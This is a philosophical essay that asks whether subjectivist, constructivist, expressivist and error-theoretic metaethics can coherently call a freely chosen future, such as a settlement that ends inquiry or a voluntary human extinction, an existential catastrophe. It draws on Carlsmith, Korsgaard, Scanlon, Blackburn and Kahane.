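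MacAskill and Moorhouse give two reasons to discount agreement like the settlers' as evidence that people would converge. First, people who express unusual moral views risk disapproval, and outward conformity can eventually change what they believe. For example, the Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president reported a divine revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Second, people have done little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who set off from the same place will be close together after ten metres whichever directions they take, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. Fifty years of debate might similarly be too short for people's views to move far apart, even if they would do so later.

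MacAskill and Moorhouse have close agreement in mind because they assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. People need much less agreement to condemn a permanent tyranny. But if the range is that narrow and people's ideals differ even slightly, each person's best future could lose most of the possible value by everyone else's standard. If existential catastrophe meant falling far short of the best possible future, nearly every future would then be a catastrophe by nearly everyone's standard.

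A definition based on expected value avoids this result. MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is about 5–10% of what it could be. Suppose the figure is 7% and the value of extinction is 0. A future that achieves 8% falls far short of the best one but is slightly better than expected, so Greaves's formula does not count it as a catastrophe.

Compromise could also reduce what is at stake. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while a utilitarian minority takes the other galaxies. Each group then gets a future close to the best possible by its own standard. Such a division works less well for the two groups in the table, because the group that counts suffering 50 times would object to suffering in any galaxy.

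### Why this ideal and not another?

Even if everyone would converge under some set of conditions, we can ask why those conditions should determine what is valuable. If there is an independent truth about value, the answer is easy, because the ideal conditions are the ones that lead people to that truth. Carlsmith takes a comparison from the philosopher David Enoch, in which the ideal judge of the time is whoever gets the time right. A subjectivist cannot give this answer, because on her theory the ideal conditions are part of what makes claims about value true.

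She can't accept just any conditions, either, since brainwashing could make the settlers want to spend their lives eating bricks. Full information seems better, because someone who had it would have learned everything there is to know about the world. But a person with full information might be unrecognisable. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of tiny mirrored machines computing something that the ordinary Carlsmith can't understand and that probably isn't conscious. The enormous Carlsmith insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, and it isn't clear why the ordinary one should believe him.

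The subjectivist could let people choose their own conditions. The settlers might trust fifty years of open debate followed by a unanimous vote. Then the settlement is right by the procedure they chose, and asking about ideal conditions adds nothing. If we reply that they would have chosen a better procedure after more reflection, we have to say what kind of reflection we mean. Carlsmith compares this to a group that can't agree on how to vote and is told to settle the matter by the best voting method.

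It doesn't help to require that people would approve of the reflection procedure after going through it. Someone brainwashed into wanting as many paperclips as possible might well approve of the brainwashing, since it led her to care about paperclips. We would also have to justify the details of the procedure, such as why the ideal is what ten copies of you would conclude after a thousand years, rather than a hundred copies or a million years.

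One reply is that we already have a reason to want better information, because it helps us get what we want. This explains why Fred should care where the diamond is, but not why he should defer to a version of himself who no longer wants diamonds. Dorsey argues that subjectivism itself requires us to idealise people's attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists have thought. If so, idealisation is more than a device for avoiding embarrassing results, but we still need to know which form of it is right.

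Another reply is to accept some vagueness. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs that takes. We could call a future a catastrophe relative to some people if almost every reasonable procedure for idealising them would lead them to reject it as a loss of most of what they value. The permanent rule of Orwell's Party might qualify relative to most people. If some reasonable procedures would lead the settlers to reject the settlement and others would not, there may be no fact about whether it is a catastrophe by their reflective standard. This reply works only if we can tell which procedures are reasonable, though people who disagree about the best one can often agree that some are hopeless.

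Carlsmith prefers to treat idealised selves as advisers, none of whom has the final say, and thinks that each of us has to choose which of them to trust. A friend of his worried that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend would be free to reject him. By the same reasoning, if the settlers learned that better-informed versions of themselves would hate the settlement, they would have a strong reason to reconsider, but they could still decide to go ahead. A critic who trusted those better-informed versions could call that decision a catastrophe, but could not claim that the settlers were bound to trust them too.

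## What do constructivists say about a fairly chosen future?

A constructivist, who derives moral truths from a practical standpoint or a suitable procedure, may still be able to call the chosen settlement a catastrophe. The argument against this rests on two assumptions, that the right outcome is whatever a fair procedure yields and that the settlers' fifty years of open debate were a fair procedure. Together they imply that the settlement was the right outcome.

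### When is a fair procedure enough?

This argument conflates two kinds of procedure that the constructivist John Rawls distinguished in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A criminal trial is a case of imperfect procedural justice. The court ought to convict the defendant only if he committed the crime, but a jury that follows every rule can still convict an innocent man. Gambling is a case of pure procedural justice. If people freely make fair bets and nobody cheats, the resulting distribution of money is fair, whatever it is, because no independent standard determines who should have won.

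The argument that a fairly chosen future can't be terrible works only if the settlers' debate was like gambling, where fair play is enough to make the result fair. If it was like a trial, its fairness gives us some reason to trust the result, but the settlers could have done everything properly and still chosen a terrible future.

The settlers probably didn't think they were gambling. Jurors argue about a verdict because they think they could get it wrong, whereas poker players don't debate who ought to win. If the settlers had believed that any unanimous choice would be right, they could have agreed in the first week to toss a coin. A constructivist might reply that people also talk when there is no right answer. Friends choosing a restaurant discuss it to learn what everyone likes, without thinking that one restaurant is correct.

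Even a pure procedure has limits. Suppose a man loses his house in a fair poker game. The winner may be entitled to the house, but the result is still a disaster for the loser, so an outcome can be just and also very bad. His children, who did not play, lose their home too, and the fairness of the game does not settle what he owed them. The settlers' descendants are in the same position as the children, except that they may like the outcome.

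Rawls's own procedure was hypothetical, not an actual vote. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains, he argued that the principles of justice are those that free and equal citizens would agree to in an "original position", where they do not know who they are or what they deeply care about. Rawls also hid from them which generation they belonged to, whereas the settlers knew that they were the generation choosing.

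Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, people might accept the original settlement, since they would be content whenever they lived. They would have an obvious reason to reject variant A, because they might belong to a generation that regrets the arrangement and can't leave. If they couldn't tell in advance which of the two they would get, they might reject any arrangement that nobody could reverse. The settlers' choice could therefore result from a fair debate and still fail a constructivist's test.

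In variant B, the result depends on whom we put behind the veil. If we include only people who will live at some time, an early end to humanity deprives none of them of life. If we also include people who might never be born, each of them has a strong reason to want humanity to continue. We can't use the procedure to decide whom to include, because we have to decide that before we can run it.

### Street's version

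Sharon Street's constructivism involves no collective procedure. Under the definition Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, a consideration is a reason for a person, A, if the judgement that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons". Guardo calls this view subjectivist because it makes A's reasons depend on what A in fact values.

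Suppose a settler judges that the comfort of the settlement is a reason to agree to it. She also thinks she would be a fool to accept any job, however pleasant, that she could never quit. These judgements are in tension. She might find a relevant difference between the two cases, for example that the job would keep her from better ones, whereas she would miss nothing better by agreeing to the settlement. If she can't, she must give up one of the judgements, and only her other judgements can determine which. If she cares more about keeping her options open than about comfort, then comfort may be no reason for her to agree, even though she sincerely thought it was.

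Her neighbour could go through the same exercise and find that everything he values supports the settlement. He would then have a reason to agree to it and she would not. Both claims can be true because they are about different people's reasons. Street's view is called Humean, after David Hume, because she thinks practical reason alone does not commit anyone to particular values. If the two neighbours start from different values, scrutiny may not lead them to agree.

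So on Street's view, a fair procedure has no special authority. Its fairness counts in favour of the settlement only for people who care about fairness or about respecting what others have chosen. Many people do, and they may well have strong reasons to accept a vote that went against them. But a critic who cared only about discovery, or a later settler who cared only about getting out, would not have to accept a choice just because it was unanimous.

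The argument therefore fails for a Humean constructivist. Like other subjectivists, she can call the settlement a catastrophe, but only relative to her own standpoint.

### Korsgaard's version

Christine Korsgaard, a constructivist who follows Immanuel Kant, thinks that everyone who acts for reasons is committed to at least one value. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, restates an argument that she first published in 1986 and answers some objections to it. The argument is roughly this:

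1. A rational person does not choose to pursue something unless she takes it to be good.
2. Most of the things we pursue are simply things we want, and they are not valuable in themselves.
3. So when a person takes her ends to be good, she assumes that she can make them good by rationally choosing them.
4. In assuming this, she values herself as someone who can choose her ends rationally.
5. Everyone else who can choose ends rationally has the same grounds for assuming this, so she must value them in the same way.

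Kant called the capacity to choose ends rationally "humanity". "Rational agency" is a clearer term here, because it doesn't suggest the human species.

Many readers have doubted the fourth step, because the source of all value might not itself be valuable, just as the sun is a condition of all life on Earth but isn't alive. Korsgaard now replies that valuing a person is just treating what matters to her as mattering. On this view, if you pursue your own interests only because they are yours, you already value yourself.

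The fifth step faces a similar doubt, since a person might value her own agency and nobody else's. Korsgaard answers by distinguishing a valuable property from a normative standing, a status that gives its holder certain rights or powers. Intelligence is a valuable property, and it seems possible to protect your own without caring about other people's. Citizenship is a standing, so if I say that I may vote because I am a citizen, I can't deny that you may vote if you are a citizen too. Korsgaard thinks that rational agency is like citizenship, and that whenever we choose an end, we claim a right to vote on what is worth pursuing.

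A realist can reject the argument's second step by holding that some things we want, such as knowledge or relief from pain, are good in themselves, whether or not anyone chooses them. Korsgaard rejects this kind of realism and explains value in terms of valuing. Unlike Street's argument, hers would, if it works, give anti-realists a standard that binds everyone who makes choices, whatever else they value.

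This standard's implications for variant B are less clear. Kant thought that a person who commits suicide treats herself as a mere means. Korsgaard observes that this makes sense if rational agency is a valuable property, because suicide destroys it. If rational agency is a standing, it is hard to see why a person could not use that standing to choose her own death, as long as she breached no other duty. Korsgaard does not defend Kant's prohibition on suicide.

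Variant B is easier to defend than suicide because nobody in it cuts a life short. If agency were a valuable property, the end of humanity would destroy the only examples of it we know of. But if we instead owe people respect for their standing, and everyone alive agrees to have no more children, it is hard to say whose standing has been ignored. The last people might still have other duties. Korsgaard thinks that animals are ends in themselves too, so on her view someone would have to arrange care for animals that depend on humans, such as dogs.

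Korsgaard's argument, at least as she now understands it, does not seem to make variant B a catastrophe. One might object that anyone who values rational agency must want it to continue. But Korsgaard says that we should value our standing as we value a role, by living up to its demands. She remarks that a man can highly value being a father without thinking badly of men who have no children. Similarly, a conscientious voter should inform herself before an election, but she has no duty to produce more voters.

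Constructivism gives us much more reason to object to a settlement that weakens people's agency. Korsgaard keeps Kant's duties to develop our talents and to avoid getting too drunk to think. She compares developing our talents to becoming a well-informed voter, and avoiding such drunkenness to not going drunk to the polls. A clear case of weakened agency is the drug in the water that keeps later generations content. Even if all the settlers voted for it, they would be using their standing as choosers to make their descendants less fit to choose.

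The original settlement has no drug, so its people could still decide whom to marry, how to bring up their children and what to do when two friends fall out. They would still be using their rational agency. But they have given up inquiry, which Korsgaard's well-informed voter presumably needs, and after a few centuries they might be poor judges of anything unfamiliar. Whether the settlement violates the duty to develop their talents depends on how much their judgment declines.

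The settlers' descendants also have a complaint that does not depend on the drug. Korsgaard compares using force on someone to depriving him of his vote, and the settlers took away their descendants' vote on how humanity should live. In variant A, the descendants would have voted against the settlement. In the original case they would have voted for it, but the settlers still wronged them, just as officials wrong a man by turning him away from the polls even if his candidate wins.

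Bostrom's 2013 definition counts variant B as an existential catastrophe, but by Korsgaard's standard a permanently sedated humanity looks worse than one that freely chose to end. Someone could define existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of most people's ability to choose for themselves, but they would still have to decide whether extinction counts, since nobody could choose anything after extinction, but nobody would be left who had lost the ability.

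### Does anyone have to be an agent?

Korsgaard's argument is a form of constitutivism. Constitutivists try to derive moral or rational requirements from what it is to be an agent, someone who acts for reasons. Enoch (2006) presents the best-known objection to these views in *Agency, shmagency*. The rules of chess specify how a knight moves, but they bind you only if you have some reason to play chess, and the rules don't provide that reason. If agency is like chess, its requirements bind only people who have a reason to be agents.

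Enoch imagines someone who admits that he can't count as an agent unless he meets these requirements, and doesn't care. In a passage quoted in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero 2009), this person says he is "perfectly happy being a shmagent". A shmagent is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim the philosopher claims is essential to agency. If Korsgaard tells him that his choices commit him to valuing rational agency, he can answer that he makes "shmoices" instead, which carry no such commitment.

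Ferrero replies that agency differs from activities like chess. You have to be an agent already to play chess or take part in any other activity of that kind. You can also stop playing chess while you think about whether it is worth playing, but you can't stop being an agent while you think about whether to be one, because weighing reasons is part of what agents do. If the shmagent asks for a reason to be an agent, he is already acting as one. If he asks for nothing and offers no argument, he poses no problem for the theory.

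This reply shows that we can't question agency from outside it, but not that agents must remain agents. Ferrero accepts that people can leave agency deliberately, for example by killing themselves or by turning into what philosophers call wantons, beings who act on their desires without ever asking whether they should. A person who decides to do this is not a shmagent, because she looks for a good enough reason to stop being an agent and so uses her agency until she leaves it.

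The settlers could likewise debate for fifty years, meet every requirement of rational agency, and then vote to turn humanity into contented wantons. On Ferrero's account, the requirements of agency would apply to that decision, but his defence leaves open whether they rule it out, because he does not try to derive particular duties from agency. Someone who thinks the vote would be a mistake also needs the rest of Korsgaard's argument.

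We can also reasonably doubt that we have a reason to do something well just because we can't avoid doing it. An inmate forced to play chess every day for the rest of his life might still see no point in winning. A defender of Korsgaard has to explain why agency is different.

Some constitutivists do not base their argument on the inescapability of agency. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) contends that philosophers have considerably overestimated the shmagency objection because both sides misunderstood what gives agency's requirements their authority. According to *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there were no reason to be an agent. Similarly, a mother has reasons to feed her baby even if she had no particular reason to become a mother.

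This last reply fits variant B rather well. Agents would have to treat one another with respect for as long as they lived, but it would not follow that there must always be agents. So even if the reply succeeds, it gives us no reason to regard the voluntary end of humanity as a loss.

### What could people reasonably reject?

According to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if it breaks principles for living together that nobody could reasonably reject, whether or not people actually agreed to them. A principle that let strong people rob weak ones, for example, would fail because the victims could reasonably reject it. Korsgaard explains that Scanlon thinks we have reason to care about this because we have reason to want to be able to justify our actions to one another.

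Objections to a principle must come from individuals, on their own behalf. This has striking consequences for extinction. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons for thinking that extinction would be wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people to suffer pain or death.
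- It would cause various kinds of psychological trauma.

She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two reasons. People who never exist have no standpoint from which to complain that nobody created them. Civilisation has no standpoint either. A person who would hate to see it end could complain on her own behalf, but that complaint would come under the fourth reason.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared peace with a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger one would end human history. If Finneron-Burns is right, contractualists can't explain the wrongness of the larger war this way. For them, it would terribly wrong the people it killed, but preventing humanity's future would not make it more wrong.

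Variant B involves no killing, but it might involve hardship, since the last generation will grow old with no younger people to nurse them or repair their homes. They agreed to this, though, and the principle that people may decline to have children seems very hard to reject. Unless the final decades are dreadful, a contractualist who accepts Finneron-Burns's argument has little reason to call variant B wrong.

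She may be wrong to exclude people who would never be born. If life can be good for someone, perhaps that person has some claim to receive it, and extinction would then be harder to justify under contractualism. But it is hard to say who holds the claim if the person is never created, and it is impossible to honour the claims of everyone who might be born.

The settlement is different because there are descendants who can object to what their ancestors did. In variant A, they could say that nobody should have the power to commit other people to a way of life they can never leave. The obvious reply is that most of them would not have been born if humanity had chosen otherwise, so the choice has not made them worse off. A contractualist can answer that we should test a principle from the position of whoever would have to live under it, regardless of which particular people they turn out to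 be. Descendants in the original settlement would be much more comfortable, but they could still reasonably want some protection in case they stopped liking their way of life.

Even if we could settle all of these cases, we could not use Scanlon's contractualism to define existential catastrophe. Greaves's expected-value test requires a number for how good each possible future would be, which contractualism doesn't provide because it is a theory of when an act wrongs someone. If an asteroid that nobody could have deflected killed everyone, it would wrong no one, but it would be an existential catastrophe if anything is. Adding up people's complaints wouldn't help either, since Finneron-Burns excludes any complaint about the lives and achievements that would have followed.

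Scanlon can get a standard of value from elsewhere in his philosophy. On his "buck-passing" view, to call something valuable is to say that it has other properties that give us reasons to act or feel in certain ways. A future full of discovery might be good because we have reason to hope for it and to regret losing it. If so, a contractualist could say that the settlers wronged nobody but that the settlement was still a catastrophe.

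But Scanlon is a realist about reasons. He thinks that what counts as a reason for what does not depend on our attitudes, even though each reason is a reason for a particular person in particular circumstances. Korsgaard reports that he once told her in conversation that argument might be unable to lead people to some reasons. That is, a person might have a reason that she cannot arrive at from anything she already believes. If so, the settlers could have had a decisive reason to reject the settlement, even if no amount of further debate would have shown it to them.

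## Can those who think there are no moral facts still use the term?

Subjectivists and constructivists think some moral claims are true, so their theories allow them to call a future a catastrophe and be right. This is harder for expressivists and error theorists, who think there are no moral facts for such a claim to report. Expressivists think people who make the claim aren't really trying to report a moral fact, while error theorists think they are trying to but fail.

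### Attitudes and plans

In *The Problems of Creeping Minimalism*, Akhlaghi (2023) says that the two most influential versions of expressivism are Simon Blackburn's and Allan Gibbard's. For Blackburn, someone who calls the chosen settlement a catastrophe expresses disapproval of it. For Gibbard, she expresses a plan, which can be for a situation she will never face. A driver can decide what she would do if her brakes failed on a hill, and someone alive today can decide that she would vote against the settlement if she were a settler. If a friend decides that he would vote for it, the two of them disagree about what to do, even though neither will ever have a vote.

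But people talk about morality as if they were doing more than expressing attitudes or plans. They say that moral claims are true, and they worry about getting them wrong. In his quasi-realism, Blackburn tries to show that expressivists are entitled to talk this way too. Ridge (2015) explains in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* that a realist starts with moral facts and treats moral judgements as representing them. A quasi-realist starts with the psychology of moral judgement and has to earn the right to say what realists say.

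One of those things is "The settlement would be a catastrophe even if everyone, including me, came to approve of it." A quasi-realist treats this as a first-order judgement about a possible situation, although it sounds like a statement of realism. The speaker imagines a world in which humanity has settled and everyone, including her, approves of the result, and she expresses the horror she now feels at that world. The approval is only part of what she imagines, so it need not make her any less horrified.

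We often make judgements like this. If you ask a father whether it would be all right to neglect his son if a head injury stopped him caring about the boy, he will say no. He thinks neglect would be wrong because the boy would go hungry, not because he loves his son now. Nor is he predicting what he would think after the injury.

A subjectivist who judges every possible future by our present attitudes can also condemn a settlement that everyone would come to like. But on her theory, those attitudes make the settlement bad, whereas an expressivist can say that it is bad because it ends inquiry. The expressivist's attitudes explain what she is doing when she calls the settlement a catastrophe, but they are not among her reasons for condemning it.

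Unlike a subjectivist, an expressivist can say that a future would be a catastrophe even if nobody ever objected to it, however long they thought about it.

### Could her deepest values be wrong?

A critic of the settlement might say, "I believe it would be a catastrophe, but I might be mistaken." If there are no moral facts, it is hard to see what she might be mistaken about.

Blackburn answers that he admires certain qualities in people who form opinions, such as information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows that people who lack these qualities often form bad opinions, and in a passage that Ridge quotes, he says that it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. When he worries that he is wrong about the settlement, he worries that he would change his mind if he improved in these ways. For example, he may never have met anyone who was thoroughly content and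 may be unable to imagine what it is like.

In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, Egan (2007) accepts that Blackburn's account explains many of our concerns about moral error but argues that it fails for the most basic kind. He calls a belief stable if the believer would keep it through any change she would endorse as an improvement. If the critic's belief is stable, Blackburn's account seems to leave her with nothing to worry about. Yet she can think that a settler's belief is both stable and wrong, because she doesn't have to share his starting point. So quasi-realism seems to imply that other people can be fundamentally wrong about morality but she can't. A settler who accepted quasi-realism could conclude the same about himself.

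Blackburn replies that Egan has confused changes that are improvements with changes that the believer would regard as improvements. A stable belief survives every change that the believer would regard as an improvement, but it might not survive every change that is one. For instance, the critic might think that only more travel, more reading and sharper arguments could improve her judgement, when she really needs a few quiet years in the country. She can therefore worry that she admires the wrong qualities.

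Ridge thinks this point is sound but incomplete, because Blackburn never says exactly what state of mind someone is in when she thinks she might be fundamentally mistaken. Ridge also finds an ambiguity in Egan's idea of a series of improvements. Suppose the critic spends a year in a trial settlement. Each month she becomes a little calmer and less curious and regards this as an improvement, and by December she approves of the settlement. She might have been appalled in January to learn how the year would end. If we judge each change by her standards at that stage, she improved throughout and her original belief was unstable, but if we use her January standards, she got worse and the experience doesn't count against the belief's stability. Ridge prefers to use the standards at each stage, because a believer has no rational way to abandon a belief that is stable in this sense.

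Ridge's own answer is that Egan's argument confuses "could" with "would". On his account, to say that something might be so is, roughly, to say that any acceptable standard for forming beliefs would permit us to believe it, given our evidence. The critic can therefore think that she might be mistaken, given her evidence, without thinking that any improvement would change her mind.

*Gibbardian Humility* (2014) instead tries to weaken Egan's objection by considering what kind of vice smugness is. This seems promising, because smugness shows mainly in how people treat those who disagree with them. An expressivist can disapprove of smugness in herself as much as in anyone else.

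In any case, the critic will never know that her belief is stable. She would have to know how she would respond to every argument and experience she would count as an improvement, including those nobody has thought of yet. So she always has an ordinary reason for doubt, since she might change her mind if she knew more. That is enough for her to want humanity to keep inquiring and to object to a settlement that ends inquiry. Egan's objection matters more to someone who wants quasi-realism to match everything a realist can say about error.

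### What is left for realists to add?

Quasi-realists can talk about moral truth because they accept minimalism, the view that there is very little to say about what truth is. "The settlement would be a catastrophe" is true if and only if the settlement would be a catastrophe. So anyone willing to say that the settlement would be a catastrophe can also call that true without committing herself to anything more.

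Akhlaghi sets out similar principles for belief, properties and representation. A sentence expresses a belief if and only if it can be true or false. The settlement has the property of being a catastrophe if and only if it is true that the settlement is a catastrophe. With these principles, an expressivist who started with disapproval can end up with a true belief that represents the settlement as having a moral property.

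If expressivists can say everything realists say, it is hard to see how the two differ. James Dreier named this the problem of creeping minimalism. It makes even moral realism hard to define, since a quasi-realist can also say that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes.

Akhlaghi concludes that no explanation of how realists differ from minimalists will satisfy both sides. The obvious explanation is that realists believe in a weightier kind of truth, such as correspondence to reality. But Akhlaghi points out that many minimalists think such truth makes no sense, so they can't use it to explain what their opponents believe. A realist can reject minimalism, but she still has to explain how her view differs from that of someone who accepts it.

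Dreier's own solution is to look at how each side explains moral belief. As Golub describes it in *Metasemantic expressivism and the question of realism part 2*, realists explain what it is to have a normative belief by referring to normative facts and properties, while expressivists refer to desire-like attitudes instead. Similarly, we could explain what it is to find a joke funny by describing amusement, without first saying what funniness is.

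Quasi-realists can use the term "catastrophe" whether or not Dreier is right, as long as minimalism is plausible and consistent with expressivism, which many realists deny. If he is right, quasi-realists are still anti-realists, and their theory explains what the term means without assuming any moral facts. If he is wrong and nothing separates quasi-realism from realism, quasi-realists already have whatever realism was supposed to provide.

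### If every moral claim is false

Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie can't defend the term this way, because they agree with realists about what moral claims mean. If "existential catastrophe" means a morally terrible loss, they have to say that nothing, not even human extinction, is an existential catastrophe. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, premature extinction would still qualify, because he doesn't require it to be bad. But an error theorist would have to add that it isn't morally bad. She also couldn't use Greaves's formula if V is supposed to measure how morally good each future is, since she thinks no future is morally better than another.

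Error theorists don't think extinction would be morally bad or wrong, but they don't think it would be morally good or permissible either, because they think nothing has moral properties. Their view therefore doesn't imply a relaxed attitude to extinction.

The simplest option for someone who thinks there are no moral facts is to drop the term, just as people who stopped believing in witchcraft stopped calling their neighbours witches. She could still talk about extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation, and estimate how likely they are. But she would no longer have an obvious reason to group a nuclear war with a contented settlement, because both were supposed to involve the loss of something worth having.

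Richard Joyce suggests that we keep moral language as a useful fiction. People who know that Sherlock Holmes never existed still say that he lived in Baker Street. In the same way, an error theorist could campaign against nuclear weapons to prevent a catastrophe, and admit only when pressed that she doesn't believe in catastrophes. But the moral fiction has no authoritative text, like Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, that establishes which futures are bad. Two fictionalists could agree to pretend that extinction is terrible and still have no way of deciding what to pretend about the chosen settlement.

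Jonas Olson thinks we should keep our moral beliefs as well as our moral language. On his view, error theorists can affirm their theory in the seminar room and still believe elsewhere that some things are wrong. He expects emotionally charged situations to revive those beliefs. Kahane discusses an error theorist who sees hooligans set fire to a cat and can't help judging that this is deeply wrong. Kahane thinks she would be switching between two outlooks, because a person can't easily believe at the same time that nothing is wrong and that this is wrong. Similarly, it would be hard to make sense of someone who was persuaded that there had never been any witches but still believed that one of the women tried at Salem was a witch.

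Olson's proposal may work less well for existential catastrophe than for cruelty to cats. Nobody will ever see the people whom extinction would prevent from being born, and most discussions of them take place in settings much like a seminar room.

Blackburn objects that if error theorists would go on talking as they did before, we have less reason to believe that moral language contained an error. Kahane replies with the example of a man who becomes convinced that he has the only mind in the world. Even if he decided to keep treating other people as he always has, our ordinary talk about people could still assume that they have minds.

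They could also redefine an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently prevents most of what we want for the future. The permanent rule of Orwell's Party would do this for most people, and whether it would depends on what they want and how the world is, not on moral facts. Greaves's formula would also work with a utility function in place of moral value. But the verdict on the settlement would again depend on who "we" are, and the critic couldn't say that the settlers are making a mistake unless the settlers have misjudged what they want.

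Sebastian Köhler and Michael Ridge propose a more ambitious reform, which Kahane discusses. They suggest that if the error theory is true, we could start using evaluative language the way expressivists think we already do. An error theorist who did this could condemn the settlement even supposing that everyone came to want it, because she would be expressing her present attitude to that possibility. This preserves more of ordinary disagreement than a definition in terms of wants does, but it requires everyone to agree to, or at least not mind, a change in what their words mean.

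### Does the error extend beyond morality?

Anyone who recommends keeping moral language because it is useful assumes that usefulness is worth something. Kahane points out that Mackie and Joyce therefore need non-moral values or reasons that their own arguments don't undermine. The obvious candidates are prudential, concerning what is good for a particular person.

It isn't clear that someone who rejects moral facts can still appeal to prudential values. *Realism and Rationality* claims that nearly all the standard arguments against moral realism also count against realism about reasons of any kind. If it is mysterious how the universe could contain a fact that we ought to help strangers, it seems just as mysterious how it could contain a fact that we ought to look after our own health.

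Whether error theorists, who think there are no moral facts, can still use the term depends on what prudential claims mean. Suppose we tell Lonnie, Railton's dehydrated traveller, that clear fluids would be good for him. If we mean that he would want himself to drink them if he were fully informed, an error theorist can accept our claim, since it is about what he would want. If we mean that he has a reason to drink them whatever he would want, she should be as suspicious of this reason as of a moral one.

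Reasons to take the means to our ends raise the same question. Some philosophers think we have no reason to pursue the means to a worthless end. If they are right and all ends are worthless, we have no reasons of this kind either. Olson tries to avoid this conclusion by explaining such reasons in terms of which actions would achieve our ends most efficiently.

Even if prudential value survives, it can't replace moral value in a definition of existential catastrophe. It would explain why a nuclear war is bad for the people who die in it and why a permanent tyranny is bad for the people who live under it, but not what is lost in variant B, where everyone agrees to have no more children. In that case the last people get what they want, and nobody else exists to be worse off. An error theorist who is troubled by variant B would do better to appeal to what she wants than to what is good for anyone,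 because people can want humanity to continue after they die even if they won't benefit from it.

If the error extends to every kind of value and every practical reason, nothing matters, and an error theorist has no reason to keep the term or to drop it. We can only ask what people who believed this would still care about. Kahane predicts that they would lose many of their concerns, because our concerns usually follow our beliefs about what is worthwhile. If a keen bird-watcher came to think that watching birds was pointless, he would probably stop caring about it. By the same reasoning, someone who came to believe that everything was pointless would probably stop caring about most things. She might keep basic drives such as hunger and the aversion to pain, but not her long-term projects.

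Kahane concedes that error theorists seem to live much as they did before, but suspects that many of them assert their theory without really believing it. That may be true, but the bird-watcher is not a perfect comparison. When he gives up his hobby, other ways to spend his weekends still seem worthwhile to him. Someone who thinks that everything is equally pointless has no such alternative to draw her away from what she already enjoys.

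### Betting on realism

Blaise Pascal argued that we should believe in God because we have a great deal to gain if God exists and little to lose if he doesn't. Kahane makes a similar argument against believing that nothing matters. If nothing matters, it can't matter whether we believe it. But if some things do matter and we believe that nothing does, we might stop caring about them, which could be disastrous. Kahane concludes that we have reason not to believe that nothing matters, and even reason not to investigate whether it is true.

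A critic can object that some things might matter while our beliefs about them are badly wrong, much as Pascal's critics objected that a different god might exist. If suffering were good, for example, someone who stopped caring about anything might do less harm than someone who worked hard to relieve suffering. Kahane replies that his argument needs only the weak assumption that our beliefs about value are more likely to be broadly right than wildly wrong.

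O'Neill (2023), in *A Normativity Wager for Skeptics*, doubts that we are entitled even to this, and points out that it changes the argument. In the simple version, rejecting nihilism is never worse than accepting it. If it might be worse, we have to weigh the possibilities by their probability. She also reports Jeffrey's objection that if nothing matters, outcomes have no value at all, not even zero, so we can't compare them with outcomes that do have value. O'Neill thinks the simple version survives this objection, because that version requires only that one choice be no worse than the other if nothing matters.

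Reducing Suffering's *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails* gives a blunter reply to wagers on moral realism. It argues that if realism is incoherent, we can't bet on it, just as we can't sensibly pray to an all-loving square circle. This would persuade someone certain that realism makes no sense, but a person who gives it even a small chance of being true can still wonder how to bet.

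Some people go further and act as if realism were true. They reason that nothing, or almost nothing, matters if realism is false, so they can ignore that possibility even if it is much more likely. Carlsmith tests this "realist's wager" with an offer from an angel. If there are irreducible moral facts that don't depend on anyone's mind, she will give you $100. If there aren't, she will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that such facts exist. By the wager's reasoning, the deal is worth an expected dollar and has no downside, because if there are no such facts, it doesn't matter who burns. Carlsmith thinks you should obviously refuse.

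The problem remains even if you give some weight to the view that things could matter without irreducible moral facts. In another of Carlsmith's examples, you think there is a 10% chance that irreducible moral facts exist, a 1% chance that things matter without them, and an 89% chance that nothing matters. Martha lets you press one of two buttons.

| | Red button | Blue button |
|---|---|---|
| It saves lives if | irreducible moral facts exist (10%) | they don't exist (90%) |
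| Lives saved in that case | 1 | 10 |
| Expected number of lives saved | 0.1 | 9 |
| Expected number of lives saved that matter | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If only the last row counts, you should be indifferent between the buttons, even though the blue one would save ninety times as many people on average. If you also think that everything matters ten times as much when irreducible moral facts exist, the blue button would have to save a hundred lives to be equally attractive.

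According to Carlsmith, the wager is mistaken because we can still have something to lose in a world where nothing matters. If there are no facts about what we should do, there is no fact that we should be indifferent. People can still want their children to be safe, and act on that. Someone who sees a deer caught in barbed wire can want to free it, and do so, without first establishing that she should.

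He compares believers in different metaethical theories to three tribes who build the same kind of temple. The first tribe thinks that a god called Galumph lives above its temples in an undetectable realm. The second thinks that Galumph is the temples, and the third no longer believes in Galumph but still loves its temples dearly. A sorcerer offers to add a few bricks to one temple in each of the first two tribes' lands if he may burn all thousand of the third tribe's temples. If the tribes consider only what is good for Galumph, they should accept, because two tribes gain and the third has no Galumph to lose. The third tribe can reasonably question why only Galumph's good should count.

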